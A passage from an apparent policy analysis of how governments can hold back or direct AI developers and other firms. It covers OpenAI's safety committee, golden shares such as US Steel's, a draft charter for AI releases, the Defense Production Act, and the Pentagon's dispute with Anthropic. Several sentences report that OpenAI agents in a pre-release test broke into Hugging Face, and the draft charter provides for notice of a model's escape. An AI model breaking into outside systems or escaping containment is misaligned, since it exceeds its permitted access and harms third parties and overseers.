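The mandate has had some effect. Kolter testified in a lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested release delays twice, and he said that nobody at the company had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the reorganisation. He had earlier declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Robert Weissman, a critic of the reorganisation, had called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

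Kolter added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. In those cases it acted like Aghion and Tirole's poorly informed overseer, who withholds consent until the evidence arrives. Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Not every delay can be attributed to the committee. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems explained the decision in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* without mentioning the committee.

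Judging the evidence takes people and time. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee had any staff of its own, and its members serve part-time. In September 2026, all of the non-profit's directors except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so most of them were overseeing their own work. OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director who would serve only the non-profit. The appointment was due by late October, and OpenAI had not yet named anyone.

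The committee's explicit power to halt applies to releases, but the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a pre-release test. The committee's approval right over "safety and security" might have covered that test, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June.

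### What the attorneys general can do

Neither attorney general can order the committee to stop a model. Their rights are mostly to information. California is entitled to 21 days' written notice before the non-profit agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a cut in the non-profit's rights to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. California can hire experts to review these steps at the non-profit's expense. It is also entitled to advance notice if OpenAI materially changes the committee's authority, though no notice period is stated. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

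Notice gives the state time to ask a court to block a change before it happens, but does not let it veto the change. The California memorandum also provides for quarterly meetings with senior managers and twice-yearly meetings with members of a committee of the non-profit's board, and it requires OpenAI to supply timely information about its operations.

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. If OpenAI abolished the committee or stripped it of its power over releases, a judge could plausibly order the company to restore it. A suit over a particular model would be much harder to win, because OpenAI promised a committee that could stop a release, and it keeps that promise even if the committee examines and approves a model the attorney general thinks is dangerous. The memorandum sets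 no fines for a breach. California's consent depended on OpenAI having disclosed all the material facts. If it had not, the state might reopen the whole reorganisation, but a court would be reluctant to unwind it after investors had put in billions of dollars.

Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and on 16 November filed California's first major suit over the company's safety practices. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*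 (2026). OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident and that every major AI laboratory faced the same problem.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld details of other incidents. No court has ruled on that claim. But the memorandum already entitled the state to regular meetings and timely information, and the state still had to use subpoenas to ask what had happened inside the company.

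## Golden shares: vetoes over listed decisions

A government that wants to block decisions itself, rather than rely on directors or a committee, can ask the company for a golden share. The company changes its charter to create a special class of stock, issues one share of it to the government, and lists the decisions that require the government's written consent. The list normally includes changes to the golden share's own terms, because ordinary shareholders could otherwise vote to remove those terms. British ministers popularised golden shares in the 1980s, when they were selling state companies to private investors but wanted to prevent foreign takeovers of some of them.

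A golden share lets a government veto listed decisions even if a founder holds 99 percent of the votes and can outvote the government's ordinary shares. It gives the government no say in other decisions, whereas ordinary shares normally carry a vote on every director and merger. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the government holds a few specific rights and the owners keep control of everything else.

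### The US Steel share

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for about $14 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase under the government's power to review foreign investment, but President Trump allowed it in June 2025. His order, the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, permits the deal only if the companies sign and continue to comply with a national security agreement. The companies have disclosed only parts of that agreement, according to the Associated Press's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025).

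The government received one share of Class G preferred stock, the G standing for gold. According to press reports summarised by the law firm Cravath, the share pays nothing and the government cannot sell or transfer it. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the part of the June 2025 charter that lists the decisions needing consent.

| Decision that needs consent | Time limit or exception |
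|---|---|
| Changing the charter | Changes the security agreement provides for |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the US | None |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying promised investments | Depends on fast permits |
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant | Until 18 June 2027; temporary idling and force majeure exempt |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | Until 18 June 2035; same exemptions |
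| Failing to follow the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Making a material acquisition of a US business that competes with the company or its suppliers | None |
| Letting average spot prices fall below 85 percent of a market index over six months | None |
| Taking direct aid from the Japanese government | Loans on commercial terms and research aid in Japan exempt |
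| Cutting employees' base salaries | Until 18 June 2030 |
| Making material changes to US sourcing of steel and raw materials | Changes meant to benefit the company or its customers exempt |

Some of these limits allow more than they appear to. If the index averaged the $865 a ton that S&P Global (2025) recorded that June, US Steel's average spot price could fall to about $735 before the company needed consent. An S&P analyst noted that the company's existing contracts made such a fall unlikely. The Associated Press also lists the transfer of jobs or production abroad among the government's vetoes. The June charter does not list this veto separately, so it presumably comes from the security agreement.

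The government holds the share permanently, but the protections it gives plants and salaries expire. The Daily Upside reported that Nippon had wanted all the powers to end after three or four years.

Two items on the list work more like orders than vetoes. Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) reports that Nippon promised to invest $10.8 billion by 2028, including $3.1 billion at Gary Works in Indiana. The company cannot cut or delay that spending without consent, so the government can in effect make it build what it promised. The trade item goes further, because the company must follow recommendations that officials have not yet made. A drafter can therefore turn a veto right into a directive right by requiring consent for a failure to act.

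While Donald Trump is president, consent must come from him or someone he designates. Under any other president, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told the Associated Press that the power belongs to whoever is president, but the charter names Trump. It also bars anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace US Steel's management, from acting as his designee.

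In November 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) designated William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department under secretary, to exercise the consent rights. The share also lets the government appoint a director, whom the companies had described as independent. Trump chose David Shapiro, a lawyer at the same department.

The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* notes that any listed act taken without consent is void. This is a strong sanction against a merger, because a court can treat the merger as if it had never happened. It is weaker against the idling of a plant, because voiding the decision does not restart the furnaces. The government would need a timely court order or penalties under the security agreement.

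The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* argues that the share is enforceable and that most legal challenges would probably fail. Courts cannot review a president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security, and the share's terms only have to address that threat. The article notes that Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a scholar of foreign investment, disagrees and thinks the government's means of enforcement are relatively weak.

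The United Steelworkers opposed the takeover partly because it feared that Nippon would move work to non-union plants. The golden share does not prevent this, according to *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article reprinted by Portside. As long as US Steel keeps its union plants open and makes its promised investments, it can shift work between American sites without anyone's approval.

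### What happened at Granite City

In early September 2025, US Steel told workers at its Granite City, Illinois, plant, which employed about 800 people, that it would halt work there in November but keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive, David Burritt, that the administration would not allow the halt, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). On 19 September, US Steel reversed its decision and said it would keep supplying the plant with steel slabs "indefinitely".

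Fortune (2025) and the Harvard Law Review article both described this as a use of the golden share, and Trump claimed to have vetoed the closure. In January 2026, Burritt told CBS News (*CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*) that the president had not vetoed anything at Granite City and that the company had since restarted a blast furnace there because demand had risen. He conceded that closing a plant would require approval. In April, he told Semafor (*US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off*, 2026) that the golden share had not changed the company's strategy.

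Asked in June 2026 whether the government had exercised its golden share in U.S. Steel, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick answered "a little bit", according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. But he then indicated that officials had not needed to use it, because they and the company mostly agreed.

All three men could be describing the same events. US Steel needs consent before it idles a plant, so an official could warn that consent will be refused, and the company could drop the plan without asking. That would allow Trump to call the warning a veto and Burritt to say there was none. Neither side has published a request for consent or a written refusal, which would show whether anyone formally used the right.

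Lutnick's warning probably did change the outcome. Higher demand may explain why US Steel later restarted the furnace, but it less readily explains why the company reversed its decision about two weeks after announcing the halt. It is harder to say whether the warning worked because of the golden share. US Steel benefits greatly from Trump's steel tariffs, which Burritt called a "game changer" and which Lutnick's department enforces, so Burritt had good reason to listen to Lutnick even without the golden share. US Steel might also have argued that a halt with workers on full pay was "temporary idling", which needs no consent.

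Lutnick described the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out". Officials talk to the company when it considers cuts, and Burritt can call Lutnick or Trump to settle a question. The government therefore learns of plans while they can still change. According to the Harvard Law Review article, this has an advantage over the fixed prohibitions usual in foreign-investment agreements, because the company can try to persuade officials that a particular closure is justified. But informal talks leave little evidence of what officials asked for, or whether it concerned a listed decision.

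The result also depends heavily on who holds the right. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor quoted by Portside, said the share would give the union significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president but was otherwise "a wild card". Other labour experts told Bloomberg Law that US Steel might hesitate to promise higher wages because it could no longer freely change its investments if the market fell.

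### British shares and the European limits on them

The British government holds a £1 special share in both BAE Systems, an arms maker, and Rolls-Royce, which builds reactors for the navy's submarines. Both companies' articles, the British equivalent of a charter, stop any foreign investor from holding more than 15 percent of the votes, and changing that rule requires the government's consent. The shares also protect rules on directors' nationality, and the one in Rolls-Royce covers certain large disposals. Neither share gives ministers a veto over a new weapon or engine, and ministers control arms exports through licences rather than through the shares.

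In October 2012, Defence Secretary Philip Hammond said that Britain would use its special share to block BAE's merger with EADS, the parent company of Airbus, unless French and German government influence over the combined company could be limited. The companies abandoned the merger days later. German opposition was probably the main reason, so the episode is weak evidence for the power of the share. Still, Hammond could state his conditions publicly and point to a specific right he would use if the companies ignored them.

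Elsewhere in Europe, governments used golden shares in energy, telecoms and airports, and the EU's Court of Justice struck most of them down. The court held that a government veto could deter investors from other member states and so restrict the free movement of capital. A government could justify a veto on grounds such as secure energy supplies, but only if it went no further than necessary. In 2002, the court ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine. Investors needed a minister's approval before their stakes passed certain sizes, and France had set no precise criteria for refusing it.

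On the same day, in case C-503/99, the court upheld Belgium's shares in the gas company Distrigaz and a pipeline operator. These shares let a minister oppose the sale or change of use of pipelines, as well as certain management decisions that conflicted with national energy policy. The companies had to notify the government but did not need its prior approval, and the minister had to act within strict time limits. He could intervene only if energy policy was at risk and had to give reasons, and his decisions could be challenged in court.

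Portugal's share in Portugal Telecom lacked such limits. In June 2010, the Spanish company Telefónica offered €7.15 billion for Portugal Telecom's stake in Vivo, a Brazilian mobile operator. Nearly three-quarters of the votes cast by shareholders favoured the sale, but the government used its golden share to block it. Eight days later, the Court of Justice ruled that the share broke EU law. Telefónica raised its offer to €7.5 billion, and the sale went ahead before the end of July. The veto had raised the price by €350 million and delayed the deal by about a month.

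EU law does not apply to US Steel, whose golden share resembles the French one more than the Belgian. The company needs consent before taking any decision on its protected list, so it cannot act if an official does not reply. The list sets no deadline for a reply and no criteria for refusing.

### China's 1 percent shares

Chinese state investors have bought stakes of about 1 percent, known as special management shares, in subsidiaries of several internet companies. In April 2021, a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. It also appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. Techdirt notes that TikTok, ByteDance's international video app, says the arrangement concerns only the business behind Douyin, its Chinese counterpart, and not TikTok or the parent company.

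*The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, says such shares give the Communist Party special votes and vetoes over corporate decisions. A 1 percent vote cannot block anything by itself, so any veto must come from the company's articles or a separate agreement. Chinese regulators can also order a platform to remove content or suspend an app without owning any shares, so it is hard to tell how much control the stake adds. Its clearest benefit to the state is probably the information that comes with the board seat.

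### A draft for an AI developer

US Steel accepted its golden share because it needed permission for a foreign takeover. An American AI developer with no foreign buyer needs no such permission, so the government would have to offer it something else, such as a loan or land for a data centre, or persuade Congress to require the share. The Harvard Law Review article found no constitutional right at stake in the US Steel terms, but an AI developer could challenge a golden share by arguing that publishing a model is constitutionally protected speech.

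Suppose the two sides agree anyway. The main article of the charter might read as follows, with the government as the holder:

> The Company shall not, directly or through any affiliate, do any of the following without the Holder's written consent:
>
> 1. merge, sell a substantial part of its assets, or let any person acquire more than 15 percent of its votes;
> 2. move its headquarters, its legal domicile or the training of Covered Models abroad;
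> 3. give anyone outside the Company a copy of a Covered Model's weights, except a hosting provider that the Holder has approved;
> 4. Release a Covered Model, unless the review period has ended without an objection;
> 5. remove or weaken any safeguard in the attached schedule after Release;
> 6. amend this article.

The words "through any affiliate" matter because AI developers often have several legal entities. Without those words, the company could move the model to a subsidiary and release it from there, or its parent could act outside the charter.

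The clauses on sales and relocation are easy to police. A sale needs a contract and usually a public filing, and the buyer's lawyers will ask for proof of consent because their client could lose what it bought without it. Public registers record a company's legal home, and a company cannot easily hide a data centre large enough to train a frontier model.

A transfer of weights is just as easy to define, because someone outside the company either has a copy or does not. The government can find out if the company publishes the weights or licenses them to a customer, but a secret copy is harder to detect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. The government would therefore also need the right to inspect access logs. Declaring a transfer void would not bring the weights back, so the agreement should include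 penalties and let the government seek an urgent court order.

The release clause depends on how "Covered Model" and "release" are defined. "Covered Model" could mean any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later versions built on it. "Release" is harder to define. Engadget reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to partners the government had approved. If a preview does not count as a release, a company could give a model to thousands of customers before the review began. But if every small update counts, reviewers would have too much work. Five developers that each released six covered models a year would create 30 reviews. If each review took 30 days, two or three would be under way at any time. If each developer submitted an update every week, about 21 would be.

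A workable definition might cover the first use of a model by anyone outside the company, its first use in the company's own business, and any later update that significantly increases its dangerous abilities. Even this definition would not have covered the pre-release test behind the Hugging Face attack. For such tests, the charter could require secure isolation from outside networks and prompt notice of any escape. Requiring consent for each test would make it harder to collect the evidence reviewers need.

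The government also needs access to the model, or its officials will be judging the company's summary of its own tests. The company should have to provide its full results and let government testers use the model with and without its safeguards, with enough computing power to test it properly. The review period should start only when all of this is in place, so that withholding evidence would delay the company's own release.

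The deadline could be 30 days, as in the voluntary federal review, with one 30-day extension if testers find something that needs more work. Silence past the deadline would count as consent, as it did in Belgium. To object, officials would have to name a danger from an agreed list, such as help with biological weapons, and explain the evidence. Their objection would block the release until the company dealt with the danger or a court overturned the objection. The deadline would prevent officials from holding back a model indefinitely by not answering, and the list would prevent them from delaying it for other reasons, such as an unrelated quarrel with the company.

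This draft would support a hold request but not a change request. The safeguard clause instead stops the company from weakening protections on its own. Officials could still try to trade their consent to a new model for the removal of a safeguard, which is another reason to require written objections on limited grounds.

A small drafting change would give the government much more power. If the list also included "fail to follow the Holder's recommendations on safeguards", worded like US Steel's trade clause, officials could recommend that the company remove a safeguard, and the company would then need their consent to keep it.

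## Priority orders and allocation under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act already lets the US president give orders to companies in which the government owns no stake, whereas a golden share requires the company's agreement or a new law. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the armed forces could get metals and machinery ahead of civilian buyers. It originally limited "national defense" to military and atomic energy work. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) traces how Congress expanded the definition to include energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the attacks of September 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure.

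The Congressional Research Service report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) outlines the Defense Production Act's three titles. Title I lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. Title III offers loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to companies that expand production of critical goods. Title VII defines terms and grants powers over information and voluntary agreements. Only Title I could let the government force an AI developer to supply something. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth probably had it in mind when he threatened Anthropic in February 2026 over its limits on military use.

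### The powers in § 4511(a)

The main provision of Title I, 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a), combines powers to prioritize orders, compel acceptance of contracts, and allocate supply. Under the priority power, the government gets the same product as everyone else, but sooner. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that agencies regularly use this power, including for software and IT services, and that its legality is well established.

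The president can also require any company he finds capable of the work to accept a contract, so a company cannot avoid a priority order by refusing to take the government as a customer.

Allocation is the broadest and least tested power. The president may decide who receives particular goods, services or facilities, how much they get and on what terms, if he thinks national defence requires it. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that the government has barely used it since.

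Under subsection (b) of § 4511, before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. CRS describes these findings as a condition for using Title I, but the subsection's wording requires them only for this kind of control. The limit therefore has little bearing on a single military contract, but it could matter a great deal if the government tried to stop a model's release.

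### One order, from issue to delivery

The Commerce Department's regulations, 15 C.F.R. Part 700, set the procedure for priority orders, known as rated orders. Suppose the Pentagon wants 3,000 AI chips for 60 days, starting on 1 March, from a cloud company that runs 10,000 of them. The contracting officer can rate the order only if it supports an approved programme, and may not ask for more capacity or an earlier delivery date than the programme needs. The order must carry a rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), a signature and a statement that the regulations apply.

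Priority orders carry one of two ratings, DO or DX. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few highest-priority programmes, which the secretary or deputy secretary of defense must approve.

| | DO order | DX order |
|---|---|---|
| Takes preference over | Unrated orders | Unrated and DO orders |
| Company must accept or reject within | 15 working days | 10 working days |
| Company must reject the date if it would delay | An accepted DO or DX order | An accepted DX order |

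An order for emergency preparedness can set a much shorter deadline, as little as six hours if a disaster has occurred or twelve hours if one is imminent.

If commercial customers have booked 9,000 of the chips, the company supplies the Pentagon with the 1,000 unbooked chips and takes the other 2,000 from those customers' orders. It may change its schedule only as much as the Pentagon's order requires. If earlier DO orders already occupy 8,000 chips, the company can't fill another DO order for 3,000 on time, so it must reject the date and offer the earliest one it can meet. For a DX order of the same size, it would take 1,000 chips from the earlier DO orders.

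The regulations also let the company refuse a rated order on several grounds, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. It may refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or an order for something it does not supply. It may also refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A cloud company that rents out chips cannot use this last exception, but a developer might be able to use it for a private data centre or for a new model it has used only internally.

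The Pentagon pays for the capacity, and the company may not charge it more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. If the company needs more chips to fill the order, it must pass the rating on to its supplier, which must pass it on in turn, so the rating on one military order can travel from a data centre to a chip factory.

A start-up that lost its chips in March might sue the cloud company for breach of contract. Section 4557 of the Act protects the company from damages for anything that results from obeying a rated order, even if a court later finds the order invalid, but it does not make the government pay the company's own losses. Chemical makers that had produced the herbicide Agent Orange under the Act later paid to settle veterans' claims and asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) because the section provides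 only immunity from claims.

A company that wilfully disobeys an order commits a crime, punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large AI developer, though its executives would take prison more seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, which is probably more useful when it needs chips by a particular date.

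### Stripping contractual limits

The government can use the Act to get priority access to computing power or to a model that a developer already sells. Using it to demand changes to a model or its terms of use is harder. Rozenshtein distinguishes between demanding a model without the developer's contractual limits on use and demanding that the developer retrain the model.

In a dispute over contractual limits on use, the government would argue that it wants the same product on different terms, since the model's weights and abilities do not change. If it relied on the priority power, the developer could answer that its usage policy is one of its regular terms of sale. The government could also rely on the allocation power, because the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses. The developer would reply that the limits are part of the service, and that a version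 without them is a new product it does not offer to anyone.

Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein gives the government a slight advantage because the allocation language is broad. The exception for regular terms of sale is also weaker than it looks because the Commerce Department can override it. A developer that has already relaxed its policy for some customers would struggle to argue that it doesn't offer a product on relaxed terms.

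The Act's past use favours the developer. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something it considered unsafe (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026). The lack of precedent does not make such an order unlawful, but it leaves a judge with no earlier case to follow.

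Even if the government won, the model might still refuse the Pentagon's requests. Removing a contractual ban on some military use does not undo the training that makes the model refuse such requests.

### Forcing a developer to retrain

A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have read the Act as letting them order things a company does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks the text does not support this reading, and that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it meant to grant one. The rule that lets companies reject orders for "an item not supplied" or "a service not performed" partly supports his view.

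The government's best textual reply is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. It could describe retraining as a development service that the company performs every day. It could also cite a partial precedent from March 2020, when President Trump used Title I to direct General Motors to make ventilators, which were outside its ordinary business. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a ventilator company, so no court had to decide whether he could force an unwilling firm to do so.

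Under the major-questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. It is a weak argument against an ordinary rated order, because Congress plainly meant the Act to authorise some compulsion, but a stronger one against a claim that the president may decide how a private company trains its AI.

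Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. A judge might still hesitate to make engineers build something that defeats their own product's protections.

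The developer could also rely on the First Amendment. If training choices are editorial decisions, an order to remove a model's objections to mass surveillance would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far the principle extends. The argument is stronger for a model's stated opinions than for whether it will guide a drone, which looks more like a product function than the company's speech.

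Many safeguards operate outside both the contract and the model's training. For example, a developer may run a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. Switching off that filter takes far less work than retraining, and a developer that already supplies an unfiltered version to trusted testers can hardly claim that no such service exists. A court is therefore probably more likely to uphold an order to remove a filter than an order to retrain.

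Officials would also have to check that the developer had obeyed. A rated order for 3,000 chips is easy to verify, but an order for a model with different values depends on engineers who know far more than the customer does. They could comply slowly or badly, and it would be hard to prove that this was wilful. As again in Aghion and Tirole's problem, the government would have the formal right to give the order, but the company would keep much of the real authority.

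A developer that received an order would most likely obey under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. But the government may never need to issue an order under the Act. Baker writes that "[s]ometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage". Legal uncertainty can strengthen an official's threat, because the company must weigh the chance of losing in court.

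### Turning allocation towards a hold

Congress designed the Act to get products to buyers, but the purpose of a hold request is to keep a product from them, so the priority power is of little use here. The Pentagon might in theory order so much of a cloud company's capacity that a developer could not launch its model, but the regulations forbid orders larger than a programme needs. Such an order also could not stop a developer from publishing its model's weights, because publishing them takes almost no computing power.

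Allocation looks more promising because an allocation order under Part 700 can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbid it to use particular materials, services or facilities. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also used allocation to bar exports of certain masks and medical gloves without its approval.

FEMA withheld scarce masks from foreign buyers to supply American hospitals, and Korean War officials withheld scarce aluminium from civilian factories to supply aircraft makers. Withholding a dangerous AI model, by contrast, would free nothing that the armed forces lack, except perhaps some chips. It would also be odd for the president to find that the model was "scarce", since the danger would come from too many people having it.

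The government could try to avoid that finding by arguing that access to a model is a service, while subsection (b) covers only materials. It would still need a link to national defence, most plausibly through critical infrastructure protection, which is part of the Act's definition. If tests showed that a model could shut down power grids, the president could argue that delaying its release protected them. Mehra reads the definition to include protecting physical and cyber infrastructure, but she also describes the Act's purpose as making essential materials available. A court that took that purpose seriously would probably reject an order whose only aim was to make something unavailable, and the major-questions doctrine would give it another reason to do so.

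An order about computing power would be easier to defend because advanced chips are scarce. The president could reserve data centres for urgent military work and temporarily forbid other uses, which might delay a developer's launch or its next training run. However, the military need would have to be genuine, and the restriction would end when the need did, whether or not anyone had made the model safer.

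Under Title VII, the government can instead approve voluntary agreements between competing companies to support national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust claims. In June 2026, CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that the president had invoked this power so that arms makers could work together on munitions shortages. AI developers that all wanted to delay dangerous models might seek similar protection, but they would need the government's approval, and no developer would have to join.

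### Information and finance

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used Title VII of the Act to collect information. It required developers of the largest models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to tell the government about their training runs, who held the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

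The reports would have made the government more likely to learn of a danger in time, but they gave it no power to act. A developer could have reported a poor test result and released the model the next day.

Mehra, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that even this modest use went beyond what the Act allows. Title VII lets the president collect information to administer the Act and to study what American industry can produce. Biden's order also aimed to reduce fraud, bias and job losses, and to help people recognise AI-generated content, none of which has much to do with defence supply. She has a good case against those aims, but a weaker one against reports on cyberattack abilities or stolen weights, which bear directly on critical infrastructure. Rozenshtein observes that Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does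 not cover AI at all.

Under Title III, the government offers financial support instead of issuing orders. In April 2026, Trump issued five determinations that let the Energy Department use it to support coal, oil, gas, grid equipment and large energy projects, some of which could power data centres. Mondaq notes that the determinations provided no new money. A company that takes a Title III loan can expect reporting, audit and performance commitments, and the department may ask for shares. The government could try to add terms about AI models, but the company could refuse the loan.

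### Trump's claim and the December deadline

In June 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether he would use the Act on AI developers. He said he would consider it but was not sure he would have to, according to TASS's *Трамп допустил использование госконтроля над разработчиками ИИ*. By September, several AI executives wanted the industry to slow down, and Trump rejected calls for new rules. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he wrote on 14 September, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He added that his administration had already stopped people in the industry from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*.

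Phillips (2026), in the Fox News article *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, linked Trump's claim to the Defense Production Act and other national security laws. Experts warned that the government had never tested such tools against frontier models. The Act supports the claim best when the government needs something quickly, such as chips to run defensive software during a cyberattack, and least when the model itself is the threat and the government needs the developer to stop.

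Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. They lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived them that November until 30 January 2026, according to CRS's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence authorisation act then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to CRS's updated *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding bill that Trump signed on 2 September extended them again, to 11 December 2026, through Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate had passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

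By 30 November, Congress had not agreed on what would follow the September funding law. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as inevitable that day, and the White House had suggested funding the government until 31 March. The next funding law would renew the Defense Production Act only if it included a separate section to do so, as the September law did.

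If the Act lapses, the government cannot use it to issue new rated orders. A few provisions have no expiry date, including the protection from other customers' claims and the power to approve voluntary agreements. The president might also find substitutes for the provisions that expire. According to Mehra, Congress let the Act lapse in 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush reproduced some of its provisions by executive order.

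Congress is considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the powers to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. In June, Representative Warren Davidson proposed adding it to the next defence authorisation act (Davidson, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The future of negotiations over that act was still uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

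The bill would let the president use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. He could no longer use it in a contract dispute with an AI developer merely because he thought it appropriate for national defence. But he can declare a national emergency himself, and the April energy determinations already rest on one he declared in January 2025.

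## Contract terms and supplier bans: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

As a customer, a government can also refuse to buy unless a company accepts its contract terms. US agencies can usually end a contract early if it no longer suits them, and they can bar a supplier from future work. A ban hurts a supplier most when it also stops other contractors from using its products, because those contractors may spend more with the supplier than the government does.

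None of these powers lets a government give orders to a company that is willing to lose the government's business. But a company that wants to keep the business must change its terms or product, so a government can use its position as a customer to press for changes it has no right to order. In early 2026, the Pentagon used all of these powers against Anthropic to remove two restrictions on Claude, the company's family of AI models.

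### The two exclusions

Most of the public record comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

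Claude Gov had looser safeguards than Anthropic's commercial models. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see how the Pentagon used the models. Claude Gov's monitoring system recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not see them, and the system could not interrupt harmful use.

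In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to "lawful" as the standard for surveillance because AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

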